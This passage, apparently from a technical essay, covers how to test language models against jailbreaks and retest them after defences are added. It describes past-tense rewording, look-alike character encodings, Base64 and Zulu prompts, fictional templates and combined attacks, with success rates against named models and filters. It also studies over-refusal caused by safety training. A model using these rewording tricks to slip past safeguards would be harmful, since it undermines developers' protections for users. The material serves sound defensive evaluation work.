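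This matters for word substitution, which also leaves the sentence structure in place. If a probe flags "How does the voyage land?", it may be responding to the pattern of the question rather than to a decoded meaning. A low score would be just as ambiguous, since the model may have decoded the request while the probe was sensitive only to the usual words.

A tester could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the disguised question the same and changing only the key. In one prompt, "voyage" stands for "novel", whose ending is secret. In the other, it stands for "film", whose ending the chatbot may reveal. If the harmfulness score is reliably higher for the first prompt across many pairs, the model has used the key to recover the meaning. The tester can include both "novel" and "film" in each key and swap only which one "voyage" stands for, so that the scores don't differ just because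 the keys contain different words.

It isn't clear how far this criticism applies to the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained their probes mainly on the final token and last layer, while Zhao and colleagues compared group averages at the end of the instruction across all layers. Latent Guard also did well on harmless questions with alarming words, where the probes failed. But this difference may come from the examples rather than the method, because Latent Guard's harmless examples included questions from the same specially written set, while the probes' harmless examples were ordinary instructions.

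Other studies are more favourable to probes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.9 even on held-out evaluations. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reached between 76% and 93% accuracy, depending on the layer, on a dataset that includes requests modified by attacks, though its training and validation prompts came from the same dataset. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. AUROC depends only on how prompts rank, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify most new prompts because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

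Wang and colleagues believe that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because three of them classified between 96.5% and 100% of requests correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original datasets, not the rewritten requests that had misled the probes, so some of the models' accuracy may have come from the same surface patterns.

### Hypothetical frames

The closest internal evidence on hypothetical framing comes from Pan, Liu and colleagues' *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, compared its activations before and after, and broke the change down into separate directions. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. In layer 14, it responded mainly to words naming the harmful subject of an example prompt. A smaller direction in the same layer responded to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical".

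The researchers then traced how much each of these directions contributed to the main refusal direction in layer 25. The main direction in layer 14 had a relevance of 0.517, and the one linked to hypothetical wording had a relevance of −0.108. In this model, the subject of the request therefore contributed strongly to refusal, and the hypothetical wording slightly reduced it. This is consistent with a model that still detects the subject despite the hypothetical wording but becomes somewhat less likely to refuse.

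The word associations come from a single prompt, written by the researchers, that also contained a persona and an instruction about how to begin the answer. Their method also detects only what the fine-tuning changed, so, as Pan and colleagues point out, it might miss an ability the model already had, such as recognising toxic content. The result is therefore better evidence of how a model learns to refuse framed requests than of whether the original model recognised their harmful intent.

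Another direction seemed to represent the form of one attack, PAIR. When the researchers removed it, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but could still refuse the other kinds.

Chowdhury and colleagues' matched pairs provide better evidence for role-play. Chua and colleagues measured only the outcome of the fixed fictional template, so the large drop in its score after training doesn't show which of the two signals the template had affected in the original model.

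### From a direction to a "belief"

The harmfulness score that Zhao and colleagues call the model's "belief" measures only whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for one set of requests than to the average for another. Their harmful requests came mostly from AdvBench and similar sets, and many of the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These sets differ in subject and style as well as in harm, so a positive score may reflect a sensitive topic, even when an answer would do no damage.

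The reply-inversion test is stronger evidence, because changing the direction underlying the score changed what the model said about harm. It doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it answers an ordinary prompt, or that the direction would respond to a request worded unlike anything in the two sets. The weaker effect on refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2 suggests that judging a request harmful is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse it.

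Refusal may not be a single thing either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found further refusal directions at right angles to the one computed from group averages, although removing them still changed the activity along that original direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones was very stable when recomputed from small random samples. But its cosine similarity with the direction from answered to refused harmless requests was only about 0.10. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the markers. The studies used different token positions, which could explain some of the difference.

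Evidence from requests that aren't harmful also supports the idea that recognition and refusal can be separate. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied unanswerable questions. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such a question was nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087.

Zhao and colleagues say their study shows that the three models they tested encode harmfulness and refusal separately, but does not fully explain how. They warn that the finding may not hold for models larger than these, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues found related directions in five model families, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Harmfulness and refusal separated consistently during the response, but at the prompt they overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma. Even within Llama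 3.1-8B, they were close together in the middle layers and far apart only in the later ones, so a tester may see one signal or two depending on the layer chosen.

HARC's training also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. On the larger Llama, scores for PAIR, persuasion and the fictional template fell below 0.01, while CodeAttack fell from 0.688 to 0.242. All of these models are open-weight. Outside testers can't compute either score for a model available only through an interface, so they have to rely on the developer to do it.

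## Retesting after a defence is added

A developer who learns that a fixed rule gets past a model can train the model to refuse the rewritten prompts or put a filter in front of it. If the tester then runs the same rule again, the success rate will probably be close to zero, but that doesn't show whether the defence responds to what a prompt asks for or to how it is worded. Suppose the chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends refuses the direct question but answers "How did the novel end?", and its developer trains it on examples of refusing such questions. The chatbot will pass the repeated test whether it learns to refuse questions about the ending in any tense or learns to refuse questions in the past tense.

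A model can also resist one known attack and remain open to a simpler one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested two OpenAI models with attack strings that GCG had optimised on Vicuna. The strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. When the requests were instead put in the past tense, the same evaluator counted success rates of 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A tester who reran only the GCG strings would have thought GPT-4o nearly immune.

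### Four sets of prompts

A retest should use four sets of prompts, here applied to a chatbot whose developer has repaired it against past-tense questions:

| Order | Prompts | Example | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same rule on new requests | "Whom did the heroine marry in the last chapter?" | The model learned to refuse particular requests |
| 2 | Held-out rules of the same kind | "How will the novel end?" | It learned one wording |
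| 3 | Rules of another kind | A member of an imagined book club asks how the novel ends | The repair covers changes of tense but not of setting |
| 4 | Harmless requests in the same form | "How did the novel begin?" | It learned to refuse the form |

Each of the first three sets is further than the last from the examples used in the repair, so the set where the success rate rises again shows roughly how far the repair generalises. The tester should run all four sets on both the old and the new version, with the same settings, evaluator and number of attempts allowed. A 5% success rate for a held-out rule after the repair is no evidence of generalisation if the rate was also 5% before.

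A rule counts as held out only if the developer didn't use it to make the repair. Testers should choose these rules before seeing any results. They also need a new rule whenever the developer trains on an old one. *AI Security Leaderboard* adapted most public jailbreaks instead of copying them, in the expectation that providers had patched the exact prompts in circulation but not the mechanism behind them.

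### The past tense as a worked case

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study (ICLR 2025) used 100 forbidden requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and the attack succeeded if the evaluator judged any response to be a jailbreak. This is not strictly a fixed rule, because a language model chose the wording, but that model never saw the responses, and a person could make the same change by hand.

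| Success rate, GPT-4 as evaluator | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o exaggerates the effect of the tense, since the past-tense version had 20 attempts and the paper gives no figure for 20 direct requests. With a single attempt, the past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% and still far higher. Success often began to level off after about ten attempts. R2D2's training against GCG evidently did little to protect it against a change of tense.

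The measured success rate also depends on the evaluator. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it was 65% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% with GPT-4 as the judge. Rewriting a request in the past tense can also change what the user is asking for. A request to write an article may become a question about how people wrote such articles, which a model can answer in general terms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this on OpenAI's o1 models, where many of the responses counted as successes would have been less useful to an attacker.

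They offer two explanations for the difference between the tenses. Developers' refusal examples may include more requests about the future or about hypothetical events, or models may treat a question about the past as harmless history. The summaries of o1's reasoning give some support to the second idea, because they acknowledged that a past-tense request might be harmful but often went on to answer it as a historical question. (For anyone hoping to repeat the future-tense test, the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions in place of the future-tense ones, presumably by mistake.)

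The researchers think that past-tense requests fall outside the data used for refusal training, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. They also suggest why refusals carry over between languages but not tenses. A model may represent the same idea similarly in French and English, but it has to represent past and present differently. The study did not test this by examining activations.

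### What the repair cost

To see whether training could close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They first retested the model on the other 50 requests, and they also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

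| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate, GPT-4 as evaluator | Past-tense success rate, Llama 3 70B as evaluator | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Every fine-tuned version was trained on the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 19,000 in the 2% mixture to about 900 in the 30% mixture. The extra over-refusal therefore comes from too few ordinary conversations, and the researchers expect more data to improve the trade-off. The model trained on the 2% mixture already compares well with Llama 3 8B, which had a similar success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

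The first row seems to cover all 100 requests, since 47% of 50 is not a whole number, so the before-and-after comparison is only approximate. But that mismatch is far too small to explain a fall from 74% to zero, and the model had not seen the test requests in training, so the repair clearly generalised to new requests in the same tense. The paper doesn't report how the repaired models handled the future tense or any other rule, so the second and third steps are missing. The harmless requests were also in their ordinary wording, so a model that had learned to refuse every question about the past, including how the novel began, could still have done well on them.

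In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated this kind of training on four open-weight models and compared it with their own method. Their method finds the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) involved in past-tense jailbreaks, rescales their output, and fine-tunes the model to refuse while the rescaling is in place. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

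| Past-tense success rate / refusals of harmless prompts | Original model | 5% refusals in training | 30% refusals in training | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% / 28.9% | 21% / 50.8% | 3% / 80.3% | 8% / 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% / 12.9% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 98.5% | 8% / 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% / 70.5% | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 94.9% | 19% / 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% / 43.5% | 21% / 57.9% | 8% / 91.8% | 9% / 69.2% |

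A mixture that works on one model can fail on another. A mixture with 5% refusals made Qwen2.5 three times as likely to refuse harmless prompts and barely harder to jailbreak. The same mixture stopped the attack on Gemma 2, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 72% to 43%. A retest should therefore also include some ordinary tasks.

ASGuard also provides some evidence for the third step. On Llama 3.1, the repair aimed at past-tense requests cut the success rate of GCG from 15% to 1% and that of LogiBreak, another attack, from 30% to 13%. But the repaired model refused two thirds of the harmless prompts, up from 29% before the repair, although ASGuard describes the repair as targeted and low in over-refusal. The model may therefore have resisted the other attacks partly because it refused more requests of all kinds.

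### Harmless requests in the same form

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured what a test with only harmful requests leaves out. (This is not the Zhang who worked on intention analysis.) They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and replaced letters with look-alike characters. They then calculated the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

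| Refusals of harmful / harmless requests | Plain text | Harm gap | Look-alike characters | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 points | 99% / 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 points | 91% / 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 points | 93% / 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 37 points | 91% / 63% | 28 points |

Under this encoding, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, although it looks like the safest model if only harmful requests are counted. The equal refusal rates do not hold for every encoding. With a different character set, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Mistral seems to become much safer when the text is harder to read.

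The researchers also tested a third condition, which kept the instructions that accompanied the encoded text but left the request in plain characters. The instructions accounted for the loss of the harm gap on two of the four models, and the encoded characters accounted for it on a third. After any repair, testers can use the same condition to check whether a model now refuses the disguised request or the text around it.

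Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed one model through three stages of safety and skills training. Its refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance, but its harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points because it had stopped refusing many of the harmless requests.

The harmless set also has to be difficult enough to reveal over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models wrote refusals to at most 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older over-refusal set, but to between 15% and 45% of those in the newer FalseReject. A defence could make a model refuse many more harmless requests without changing its XSTest score much.

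Models that often refuse harmless requests can still comply with harmful ones. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. This is consistent with the fine-tuning results. Adding refusals to one model's training can both raise over-refusal and lower the attack success rate, but differences in how developers train their models can hide that relationship in a comparison between models.

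### Whether later defences carry over

Newer models resist past-tense requests better, but not uniformly. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published tests of its own models and two of Anthropic's, using 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, with some external safeguards relaxed. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 still regularly complied with past-tense requests, more than a year after the study appeared. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks, but the past tense was their main weakness. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was more resistant.

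OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its usage policies before they answer. This did not protect o1-preview, though it seems to have helped o3. The evidence that reasoning helps in general is mixed. In another OpenAI test, models had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer, and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning. OpenAI reread many of the apparent jailbreaks and attributed most of the difference between the Claude models and o3 in the first test to errors by its automatic evaluator, so the ranking is weak evidence.

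Input filters can miss the same attacks as the model they protect. OpenAI's filters for the o1 models blocked 78% of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions, although nobody had designed those versions to evade a filter. Similarly, in *JailbreakRadar*, a filter that stopped copied prompts missed prompts in Base64 and Zulu. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that detecting a harmful answer should be easier than anticipating every way of asking for one. This is plausible because a useful answer has to contain the forbidden details however the request is framed, but they did not test it. An output filter would still have to handle answers that are encoded or in another language.

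A filter also makes the retest harder to interpret. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusal, and retraining the model would not have removed its blocks. Where possible, testers should record which layer stopped each request, and developers should also test the model without its filters.

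A model that resists each rule-based attack alone may still fail when they are combined. OpenAI found that its reasoning models and Anthropic's generally resisted encodings and distracting instructions, but that some combinations succeeded. In a very small study of one open-weight model, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that a single technique succeeded in one of seven harm categories, and combined techniques in five.

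The largest recent test of combinations, in June and July 2026, is *AI Security Leaderboard*, which ran 1,000 random combinations of fixed techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. It calls a combination "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five high-risk domains. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in either set. Some developers' defences therefore withstand many combinations, but these tests can't show whether this is due to training or filters.

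Finding no universal combination also doesn't rule out effective attacks. A combination that worked on 60% of requests would not count as universal, and the sample could have missed universal ones. If 1,000 random draws produce none, the usual 95% upper limit on their share is about 0.3%, or around 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations.

Model updates need the same retest even if the developer has not announced a repair. In biology, the expert's set contained ten universal combinations on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The strongest attack in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% of requests to the later Fable 5.1.

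Testing with direct requests alone would miss many differences in how models respond to jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.3% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Under five jailbreak methods, the older model's rate rose to 33.1%, while the newer one's fell to 1.7%. These rates don't measure how the newer model responds to harmless requests framed in the same ways.

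### Reading a repair that works and costs something

Suppose a tester applies one rule to 100 forbidden requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, before and after a repair. None of the requests was in the repair's training data.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests answered | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 | 20 |

Both changes are too large to attribute to chance. The tester can then estimate how much of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The model used to answer 97 of the harmless requests and now answers 80, about 18% fewer. If it had become 18% less likely to answer any request in this form, it would still have answered about 33 of the forbidden ones. It answered five, so most of the improvement is specific to forbidden requests. If every unanswered forbidden request was a refusal, the harm gap has widened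 from 57 to 75 points.

Whether the defence is worth adding depends on what share of requests in this form are forbidden. If one in ten is forbidden, the model refuses between four and five more harmless requests for each harmful answer it no longer gives. If one in 1,000 is forbidden, as might be true of questions in the past tense, it refuses about 485 more.

The tester should conclude that the repair works against this rule at this attempt budget, and that the model now refuses about one in six of the harmless requests it used to answer. To claim that the model now recognises the intent, the tester also needs results from other rules. If the success rate of a held-out rule of the same kind falls from 30% to 6%, the repair works beyond the original wording, but if it only falls to 28%, the model has probably learned the wording.

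Before accepting the extra refusals, the developer could add harmless examples in the same form to the training data, which removed most such refusals in *WildTeaming at Scale*. This would be a new repair, so the tester would have to run all four sets again.
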